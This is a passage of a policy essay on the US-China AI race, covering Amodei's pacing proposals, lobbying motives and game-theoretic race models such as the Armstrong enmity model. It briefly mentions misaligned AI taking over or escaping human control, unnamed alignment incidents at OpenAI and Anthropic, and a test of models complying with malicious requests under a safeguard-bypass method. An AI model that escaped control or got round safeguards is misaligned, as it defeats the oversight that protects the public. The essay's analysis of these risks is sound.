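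Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him agreeing with Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei gives two reasons. The Chinese projects would run risks with alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Even if nothing went wrong, China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-controlled drones.

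To prevent this, Amodei wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible". TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he called for ending AI chip sales to China and penalizing distillation.

The plan also cannot be completed without China as a partner. The New Indian Express describes four levels of possible agreement, rising from a ban on biological weapons made with AI to a full pause. One of the higher levels is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. Amodei considers a full pause unlikely.

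The two roles both follow from Amodei's belief that a Chinese lead would do great harm. On that view, American companies can slow down only a little on their own, and any longer slowdown needs China's agreement. But this need doesn't make agreement likely, and the measures that widen the American lead may give China less reason to agree. The essay's emphasis reflects this, with three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about incidents with Beijing, according to the New Indian Express.

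Amodei's language also changes with the nationality of the developer. He treats the OpenAI incident as a warning to the whole industry, and admits that similar but less severe ones have happened at Anthropic. Yet he writes that Chinese projects will run the alignment risks that American companies "are carefully preventing". The incidents he has just described suggest that American companies had not prevented them. Figures in Anthropic's *2028* would support a claim that Chinese developers take greater risks, but not that American developers have the risks under control. The paper notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model, under a common method of getting round safeguards, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

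In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei restates the third step as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He praises the White House for establishing the incident channel. He rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

Most of the sequel, however, is about American law. Amodei wants developers to assess the risks of models they train or use internally, and government agencies or licensed testers to examine the most advanced ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones, and the government could stop a company from training or using a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei also considered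 limiting the computing power that companies use for research into new capabilities, but now prefers thresholds based on what a model can do.

Anthropic has begun to apply a weaker version of these rules to itself. It plans to test a 14-day waiting period, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a report in Greek, lists familiar requests on China: a block on shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, an end to remote Chinese use of data centres, better protection for trade secrets and stronger action against distillation.

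Both essays treat China as an adversary, and Amodei would probably accept that description. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) quotes him telling CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China".

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter from a freelance policy adviser, objects that nobody can expect China to negotiate after being called "authoritarian", a "grave danger" and "militarily existential". The writer cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating against a common threat, but concedes that the study was about public opinion, not leaders. The two governments agreed on their incident channel in the same month that Amodei's essay appeared, so his words did not prevent at least one modest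 agreement. The study's finding would matter more for an agreement to slow AI development, which would require much more of both publics.

### Why they use this language

American companies have used China to argue against regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind "Chinese competitors". In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The website said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its head argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI later launched a political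 fund that raised more than $100 million. One of its aims is to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

InfoCom reports that Trump has cited the danger of China closing the AI gap as a reason for milder rules.

Transformer, which gathered most of these cases, is not a neutral source, because the article's author and the magazine's editor also co-wrote a paper on how the industry has used the race narrative. But the advertisements and donations are on record, and they leave little doubt that companies use fear of China as a lobbying tool. It is harder to show that the companies don't believe what they say, because people who sincerely feared China would lobby too. The best evidence of insincerity is a report that Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to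 keep up. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch".

Anthropic asks for more regulation, so lobbying against regulation cannot explain its language about China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Amodei also opposes a federal law that would broadly override state rules, and any weakening of companies' liability for harm. To people who cite China as a reason not to regulate, Amodei replies that the US government has other ways to restrain China, and that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Opponents of SB 1047 started from the same fear of China but argued against regulation.

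Critics offer a different commercial explanation for Anthropic's position. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler's theory that industries tend to capture the regulation meant to control them. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and was about to sell shares to the public while boasting of a market worth $30 trillion. A slowdown could protect a leader's lead, while export controls and action against distillation would weaken its cheapest competitors.

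Anthropic's requests fit its interests, but the timing of the sequel fits them less well. Amodei published it 11 days after the company's shares began trading, when he no longer needed to impress buyers in the offering, and announced a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model. A company that wanted to look responsible might well accept so short a delay, though. Amodei writes that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when this brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture, and that it has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission. Its 2025 decision to bar Chinese-owned customers did lose it revenue, although it also kept Claude from companies that might have copied it.

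Government contracts are a more obvious motive for companies that sell to the military. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, has said that either America will own AI or "our adversaries China and Russia" will. After Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War". Read literally, "war" makes China an enemy, which is stronger language than any in Anthropic's paper. Both companies had pushed for the Pentagon to spend more on AI, and its budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale received one for $249 million, though the Pentagon might have spent the money anyway. These companies earn more when officials see China as a military threat, and they have used the harshest language about it.

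American politicians risk much less by sounding too harsh about China than by sounding too mild. Samm Sacks told Transformer that it is "an open secret in DC" that people can get anything done by attaching the word China to it. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at an event with two Chinese scientists in 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how a scandal about Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive, whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, led both Republicans and Democrats to push for tighter chip controls.

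None of this rules out sincere fear, which is the simplest explanation for some speakers. Biden's officials kept returning to China in background conversations with Axios reporters, where they had less reason to perform than in a speech. Jason Matheny, one of the people behind the export controls, had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford. Amodei has held much the same view of China since at least 2024, although he changed his mind about slowing down in 2026. In 2024 he proposed that democracies build AI quickly while denying rivals the chips to do the same. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, he wrote that its releases made export controls "even more existentially important", according to ChinaTalk.

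When Qian visited Washington, several people told her that the United States should get further ahead of China so that it could then slow down. She asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian concludes that the worry about China is more psychological than technical, and that it leads people to mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. If she is right, a bigger lead alone will not make Americans comfortable with slowing down.

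These explanations fit different speakers. Lobbying best explains the campaign against SB 1047, and contracts explain much of what Palantir and Scale have said. Amodei's record suggests that his fear is real, though his company also gains from the policies he recommends. Chinese statements deserve the same suspicion. Anthropic notes that the people in China who call export controls futile are mostly CCP officials and state media, and suspects them of trying to influence American policy. Chinese executives who need the chips describe the controls as a serious obstacle.

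## The argument for treating a rival AI power as an adversary

People who call China an adversary in AI have different motives, but most of them rely on the same argument. It has four premises:

1. A lead in AI can become lasting military or political dominance.
2. China would use such a lead to dominate other countries.
3. China is trying to get that lead.
4. China would exploit any restraint by the United States.

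People who make this argument conclude that the United States must hold China back and outpace it. A Chinese official who applied the same reasoning with the two countries swapped would conclude that China must hold the United States back and outpace it.

*Against racing to AGI* sets out a similar argument and rejects it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a government acting on this argument has two tasks: to avoid rules that would slow its own developers, and to slow those of its competitor. A government can do one without the other. Amodei's plan, for instance, would slow developers in both countries. People can therefore treat China as an adversary without wanting the United States to race at full speed.

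### How a lead could become dominance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as one large enough to allow complete world domination. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes how AI could provide one. He expects AI and robotics to automate all labour. Economies could then grow by tens of percent a year, and rapidly multiplying robot factories could produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Aschenbrenner admits that many frictions could slow this, but he thinks a decisive military advantage would require "no godlike advances".

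In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei compared very powerful AI to a country of 10 million people, all as able as Nobel laureates in every field. Such a workforce could speed up a country's science and economy, analyse its intelligence and control its drones.

Critics reply that "lead" is too vague to support such a large claim. Bauschard asks which abilities a country leads in, by how much and for how long. One country can have the best model while another has the best robots or uses AI in more of its factories. He thinks a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. China would have a serious advantage if it could break into American weapons systems and the United States could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them, but not if it merely ranked higher on a leaderboard.

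Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, divides the contest into computing power, models and applications. It put the American advantage in computing power at about ten to one and estimated that this gave the US a lead of one to two years. It describes China's plan as "fast follow", in which China accepts weaker models for about ten years while it catches up in chipmaking and uses those models in robots, drones and missile targeting. If the plan succeeds, the country with the best models may not have the best army.

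Whether the leading country could overpower a rival also depends on the size of its lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might be able to overpower a country at level 15 but not one at level 29. The follower can stay close by distilling the leader's models or stealing them. In 2025, experts generally rated AI companies' security at two or three on a scale from one to five, where five means resisting the best efforts of a powerful state. A desperate follower could also sabotage the leader's data centres or fire missiles at them.

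Even Aschenbrenner's scenario requires a lasting lead, because he allows up to a decade for the leading economies to far outgrow the rest. Epoch AI measures an average gap of seven months between the best American and Chinese models. If two economies of equal size both began growing by 30% a year, but one started seven months later, it would stay about 14% smaller. That is a real disadvantage, but it would not leave a nuclear-armed country unable to resist the other.

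Aschenbrenner's defenders can answer that the gap may not stay at seven months. If recursive self-improvement keeps speeding up progress, as Amodei says it has since roughly the summer of 2026, a country seven months behind could be far behind in ability.

But faster progress also makes it more likely that nobody stays in control, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, and a country cannot dominate others with a system it does not control. Bauschard finds the same problem in an essay by Amodei, who warns that AI could escape human control but assumes that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese state. It is consistent to fear both outcomes, since nobody knows whether control will succeed, but the more likely one is, the less likely the other is. The premise is plausible for a large and lasting lead in abilities with military uses, but nobody has shown that it holds for a lead of a few months.

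### What China would do with a lead

The usual reason for expecting the worst from China is its political system. A government without free elections, independent courts or a free press has fewer people who could stop it from abusing a decisive advantage. Proponents of racing fear that such a government would make its dominance permanent, abolish elections elsewhere and use AI to control whole populations. Anthropic adds that the countries leading in AI can shape the rules for it, and wants those countries to be democracies.

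How a government treats its own citizens is a poor guide to how it will treat other countries. Some dictatorships leave their neighbours alone, and democracies have invaded other countries. Foreigners need to know whether a government is aggressive, and China's claim to Taiwan is better evidence about that than its censorship is.

A second defence doesn't depend on the rival's political system. Leaders and intentions change, so a careful government looks at what a rival could do rather than what it now wants to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that a rival state with a decisive advantage would be a grave threat to national security even if it never tried to spread its system. This is the better defence because it requires no prediction about Chinese leaders, though it also gives other states a reason to treat the United States as an adversary.

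Many American statements give Chinese leaders reason to worry. Amodei wants the democracies' lead to be as large as possible. Rendall and colleagues write that Aschenbrenner's plan seems to assume the United States would either intimidate China into accepting American safety rules or disarm it and overthrow its government. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". State newspapers exaggerate, but a Chinese official could reach a similar view from the American texts alone.

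An American lead could also endanger Americans. Rendall and colleagues note that a monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home, because its surveillance and persuasion tools would work on any population. Elections and courts lower this risk only if they still function after the technology arrives.

A person who values democracy still has reason to prefer an American lead in AI to a Chinese one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish this moral claim, that one country's victory would be better for the world than the other's, from the claim that racing is in a country's own interest. The moral claim gives Chinese leaders no reason to accept second place.

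### The evidence on whether China is racing

*Against racing to AGI* defines a country as racing if it makes decisions about advanced AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. Many Chinese actions that alarm Americans, such as smuggling chips or building military drones, do not meet this definition. One would also expect them from a country that wants a strong economy and army.

In 2024, influential people in China disagreed about whether to restrain AI development. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, described the disagreement in *Panda vs. Eagle* (2024). He cites The Economist's report that Zhu Songchun, who directed a state-backed programme to develop AGI, and Yin Hejun, the science and technology minister, were resisting any restraint. Other prominent people, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, had warned that reckless AI development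 could threaten humanity. Xi Jinping sent Yao a letter of praise that June, and in July he raised the risks of AI at a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Brakel concluded that the cautious side seemed to be winning for the time being.

The evidence from 2025 more clearly suggests that China was not racing to build AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and thought current methods would probably not be enough to reach it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national goal, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Astral Codex Ten reached a similar conclusion from China's strategy, arguing that a government that expected superintelligence would hardly accept being one or two years behind, because whoever was ahead might get there first and make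 China's robots and drones irrelevant.

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear to be racing. They pointed out that neither China nor the United States had imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons research, and that the United States had repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which a government set on winning a race would be unlikely to do. Among the signs to the contrary, they cited an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. But Chinese developers have continued to publish the weights of most of their best models, which China would probably stop if it believed it was building a decisive weapon.

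These assessments are less independent than they look. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also co-wrote the October 2026 paper with a third author, and both papers draw on Ó hÉigeartaigh's research. All of the assessments rely on public evidence, so they could miss a secret project. But a project of the necessary size would be hard to hide because it would need a large share of China's scarce chips.

The shortage of chips also makes Chinese intentions harder to read, because a country that cannot race looks much like one that does not want to. Some of China's apparent restraint may result from export controls. If so, the controls are working and Chinese ambitions are greater than they appear.

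Chinese leaders' beliefs about superintelligence can also change quickly. Much of the evidence comes from before the acceleration that Amodei describes, which Chinese officials can observe too. The evidence counts against a Chinese race to superintelligence up to October 2026, but it is a much weaker guide to what China would do if its leaders became convinced that superintelligence was near. The argument for treating China as an adversary can therefore rest on a weaker premise, that China is likely to race in future.

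### Restraint and the prisoner's dilemma

In his 2025 interview, Amodei said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. He reasoned that American companies can slow down together because one law binds them all, but no authority governs both the United States and China.

This argument draws on the prisoner's dilemma, a problem from game theory in which two players choose separately whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated than if both refused. With AI, cooperating means not racing. *Against racing to AGI* scores the possible outcomes, using the same scores for both countries, and then revises the scores three times.

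| | Neither country races | One's own country races alone | Both race | Only the other country races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that a lead brings dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, if China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. It should therefore race in either case. China faces the same choice, so both countries race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

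The first revision lowers the score for a mutual race because racing is dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five dangers: misaligned AI could take over, people could use obedient AI to seize power, a country that feared losing the race could start a war, a series of shocks could overwhelm societies, and people could gradually hand over control to AI until they could not get it back. Better alignment would directly remove only the first. Addressing the others also requires laws, treaties and time to adapt, which faster AI does little to provide.

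A race would also hurt alignment research. If AI develops twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are much less useful too, because a developer in a race may be unable to stop when a test gives a bad result.

These dangers make a mutual race worse, but they do not change the choice in the table. Racing against a racing rival still scores 1, and holding back still scores 0. The next revision lowers the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, which also changes little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. This is true in the strict sense, because racing and holding back score the same if the rival holds back. But racing still scores higher if the rival races, so a government unsure of its rival would race.

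The conclusion changes only in the last row, where mutual restraint scores 5 because the two countries can also work together to reduce the dangers. The game is now a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag. Each country does best by doing what the other does. With these scores, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that China will. The exact threshold means little, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only as a ranking. But expectations still matter, and a government that regards its rival as an adversary will expect less restraint from it. Mutual restraint deserves a 5 only if cooperation works, which depends partly on whether each side can check what the other is doing.

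### If a race could destroy both sides

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum score losing as the worst outcome in their table. They mention that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, but they leave this out of their scores.

Suppose a mutual race scores −10. The best reply to a racing rival is now to hold back, because 0 is better than −10. With the other scores from the first row, the game becomes chicken, in which each driver wants the other to swerve. Each country then has a reason to look reckless to make the other give way. With the other scores from the last row, holding back is best whatever the rival does.

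Supporters of racing can object that China could lose control of its AI and destroy everyone even if the United States holds back. The choice then depends on how much danger a second racer adds. Suppose that a catastrophe scores −20, and that without one a mutual race scores 2 and losing scores 0. If China races alone and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, holding back scores −2 on average. If the United States also races and the risk rises to 25%, racing averages −3.5, which is worse than holding back. If the risk rises only to 15%, racing averages −1.3, which is better.

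Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race regardless of what other countries do, and that a country's own choice affects what its rival does. They take no position on whether a country should race if its rival were certain to.

Restraint also comes in degrees, and mild restraint would give China almost nothing to exploit. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the safety rules under discussion in late 2025, which mostly required companies to test their models and publish their safety policies, would add 1 to 2% to the cost of training a model. An American developer that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one 9.8 times as large.

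Slowing the development of new models would be a bigger sacrifice, but Chinese developers might slow down as well. *America First*, a 2026 essay, suggests that slower American progress would probably slow open models elsewhere too, so the United States might keep its lead. One possible reason is distillation, because a developer cannot train on the answers of a model that does not exist yet. The essay calls this speculation. It becomes less plausible the longer the slowdown lasts, because Chinese researchers would have more time to make their own advances.

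### The security dilemma

The security dilemma that Brookings warned of can turn two countries into adversaries even if both want only safety. A country that cannot tell whether its rival's precautions are defensive assumes the worst and responds. The rival then takes that response as proof of hostility and escalates.

American officials restrict chip exports to China to keep the chips out of Chinese weapons. Chinese leaders who see the policy as a bid for permanent superiority have a reason to spend more on their own chips and on military AI. American officials can then cite that spending as evidence that they were right to impose the controls.

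AI makes the problem worse. Chips and models that help design medicines can also help guide drones, so their purpose is hard to see from outside. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than missiles and planes, and that tests of its abilities are unreliable. Two governments could therefore each conclude that they were stronger and would win a war. If both expected one side to pull far ahead, the weaker one might prefer to act before that happened.

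Brakel thinks that in a race to AGI, China or Russia would probably attack first if they believed the United States was about to gain a decisive military advantage. Bauschard writes that a large American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if they believed American companies were close to AGI.

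Rendall and colleagues are less sure. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government that could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself might take a similar risk. Disbelief in superintelligence has probably helped to prevent conflict so far.

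Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that the major powers maintain stability by deterring one another from building superintelligence, with each threatening to sabotage any project that tries. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this strategy could buy time but are unsure whether it is wise. If AI projects become hard to hack, the powers could only threaten to bomb them. The threat would also weaken over time, as better algorithms made huge data centres less necessary.

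Calling a rival an adversary could make it one, much as Arbel and Tokson think that talk of a race can start a race. Chinese leaders may conclude that they have to race to avoid domination, or that the United States would never agree to mutual restraint, even if it would. *Against racing to AGI* calls this a possible self-fulfilling prophecy.

China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, even though the United States has restricted chip sales since 2022 and its officials and companies have talked about a race for years. One explanation is that a threat to win a race to AGI does not frighten people who think AGI is far away. If Chinese leaders come to share the American view of the technology, the same threat will frighten them more.

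Some defensive steps avoid most of the dilemma. An American company that protects its models from theft, or repairs flaws in its software, becomes safer without threatening China. A ban on chip sales protects the United States by making China weaker, so it is bound to look hostile. A government that wants protection without driving its rival to race has reason to do as much as it can through security measures before it turns to bans.

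### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both argue that holding China back would make AI safer for everyone. In his 2025 interview, Amodei said that if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months of that lead on making its own systems safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, he said, there would be "no options", because neither could stop without falling behind, and the United States would have to fear both unsafe Chinese AI and Chinese domination.

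A country can widen its lead by speeding up or by holding its adversary back. Amodei prefers to hold the adversary back with export controls, because speeding up uses up the time that the lead is supposed to provide. In November 2026 he asked Congress to pass three bills that would tighten the controls, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

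The plan works only if the United States has enough of a lead to spend some of it. By late 2026 Amodei himself put the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In his example he proposed spending a quarter of the lead, which would now be between six weeks and three months.

The leader also has to slow down, and that decision rests with individual companies rather than with the country that holds the lead over China. The top American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that spent six months on precautions might stay ahead of its Chinese competitors but would fall behind its American ones. Amodei answers that a law could make the American companies all slow down together. However, Kumari reports that President Trump opposes a slowdown because he wants to keep the lead over China, and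 Rendall and colleagues doubt Aschenbrenner's assumption that Washington would make safety a priority once it was ahead. Amodei notes that a White House accord has since supported placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Those evaluators would slow a company down only if they could delay a model.

The best evidence that a leading company will give up time for safety is Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if its safety and security work was not far enough along by January. But this is a single delay by one company, and Anthropic could have used those weeks to catch up on other work.

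Getting ahead can also speed up everyone else. Amodei admits that a leading company accelerates the whole field, although he thinks it has more power to spread good safety practices. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's effort to lead draws others into a race to superintelligence, while the safety practices it spreads are still badly inadequate. A country that tries to lead could likewise draw other countries into a race. Export controls add less to the pressure to race than faster American development would, because they slow China down, but they make the security dilemma worse.

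And China would reach the dangerous stage eventually. A lead gives the United States time to make its own AI safe, but it does not make the Chinese systems that arrive a year later any safer. Amodei said in 2025 that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. A lead only postpones the danger unless Chinese developers adopt such methods or the United States uses its lead to stop them from building dangerous systems.

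The extra time has become more useful since the interview. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. Today's models are strong enough to do so, and he believes that "an extra year or two" of alignment work would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But a one-year delay would use up the whole US lead over China by his own estimate, and a two-year delay would put China well ahead unless it slowed down too.

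## How enmity changes safety in models of an AI race

In a prisoner's dilemma, a country can only race or hold back, but a real developer also decides how careful to be while it races. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of that decision, which researchers still build on. In the model, a number called enmity measures how bad a team thinks a rival's victory would be compared with a catastrophe.

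### The Armstrong model

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is how fast it could work without precautions. Each team then picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins every team. At a safety level of 0.7, for example, the chance of disaster is 30%. The losers' precautions don't affect that chance, because only the winner finishes its AI.

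| Outcome | Value to a team |
|---|---|
| The team wins safely | 1 |
| A rival wins safely | 1 − e |
| Disaster | 0 |

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins. At e = 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader has to choose its safety level, s, with the follower's options in mind:

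1. The follower can win only if its own safety is below s − D.
2. If it wins that way, the victory is worth less than s − D, because a safe win is worth 1 and the chance of one equals the winner's safety.
3. If it accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the follower.
4. The follower therefore wants to overtake only if s − D is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

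The leader can afford a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1. If it were any more careful, the follower would gain by cutting precautions and overtaking. This matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0 |

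At e = 0.5, for example, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.2, which would be worth just under 0.2. Accepting defeat is worth half of 0.4, or 0.2, so the follower has no reason to overtake.

In this calculation, the leader's precautions depend on the follower's enmity, because the leader is guarding only against the follower's temptation to overtake. This is easy to miss because Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same level of enmity, e. If the United States is ahead, the precautions it can take without being overtaken depend on how bad Chinese leaders think an American victory would be.

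The formula partly supports Amodei's case for a large lead, since a bigger D lets the leader be more careful. But a policy that widens the lead can make the follower more afraid of losing. If export controls raised D from 0.2 to 0.3 and e from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader's safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.33. These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has measured D or e for real AI powers.

D/e is also an upper limit. A leader that expected the follower to abandon all precautions would choose a safety level of only 0.2 to stay ahead, even if enmity were low. Wrongly expecting a rival to be reckless can therefore reduce safety as much as enmity can.

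### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average danger when chance decides each team's capability. They draw each capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. At μ = 1, the largest possible advantage in skill is equal to what a team gains by dropping all its precautions. Their formulas then give these probabilities of disaster:

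| Teams and enmity | Teams know no one's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every column. More teams usually increase it, because a close competitor is more likely. The exception is a race in which capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams take risks in such a race, and a weak team is unlikely to win when there are many teams. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

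Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each team then has to choose one safety level for every situation it might be in. When teams know their position in the race, those with a reason to cut corners do so. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind.

Enmity (e) and μ determine whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own. With two teams, full information is safer when e = 0.5 and μ = 1, as the table shows. When e = 1 and μ = 2, full information is more dangerous, with a risk of 42%, compared with 33% when teams know only their own capability.

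Armstrong and colleagues recommend lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They sum this up as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." The slogan is misleading because nothing in the model represents friendliness.

### What enmity measures

Enmity, e, measures how bad a competitor thinks a rival's victory would be compared with other outcomes, whatever the competitor feels about the rival. An American official may like every Chinese scientist he has met and still think that a Chinese victory would end democracy, which puts his e close to 1. Two laboratory directors who can't stand each other may both think that the world would be fine if the other one won, so their e is close to 0. Personal dislike can raise e, but so can a calm prediction about what a government would do with its power.

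Because e is a ratio, it also depends on how bad a disaster would be. Suppose a government values victory at 10, defeat at 0 and disaster at −10. Defeat is then half as far below victory as disaster is, so e is 0.5. If the government comes to believe that disaster would mean human extinction and values it at −90, e falls to 0.1, even though the government fears its rival as much as before. People who want safer AI can therefore try to lower enmity without defending the rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two countries choosing between a race and a moratorium, similarly allows the harm from losing control of AI to exceed the benefit of winning. It argues that self-interest could then lead countries to a moratorium.

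Changing the prize can also lower e, even if the rivals like each other no better. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to Armstrong's model a promise by every company to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose e is 0.8 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 75%. If the companies pledge half the profits to causes that they value 60% as much as keeping the money, they behave as if e were 0.5, and the chance falls to 60%. If they pledge about 83%, the leader can choose complete safety.

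The promise works only if the companies believe it, and a winner with enough power might break it. The idea also applies better to money than to military power, which a country cannot easily give away after winning.

A state with low enmity may be more careful in a race but also more willing to enter one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models states' decisions about whether to race and assumes that losing to a rival is as bad as catastrophe. It concedes that this is probably unrealistic, since states would likely rather lose to humans than be destroyed by AI. Correcting the assumption could make racing more tempting in some cases, because losing would seem less terrible.

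Armstrong and colleagues leave out values of enmity (e) above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory. Appeals to a shared danger would rarely persuade a government that thought this way.

### A laboratory race between strangers

Real developers have not raced to the end, so researchers have paid people to play a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and paired them, with each playing a company developing a technology. The game builds on a model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which teams that skip precautions work faster but bear the risk themselves.

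In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. When one player chose Unsafe and the other Safe, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player earned 0.6. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 units, or the two split the prize if they were level.

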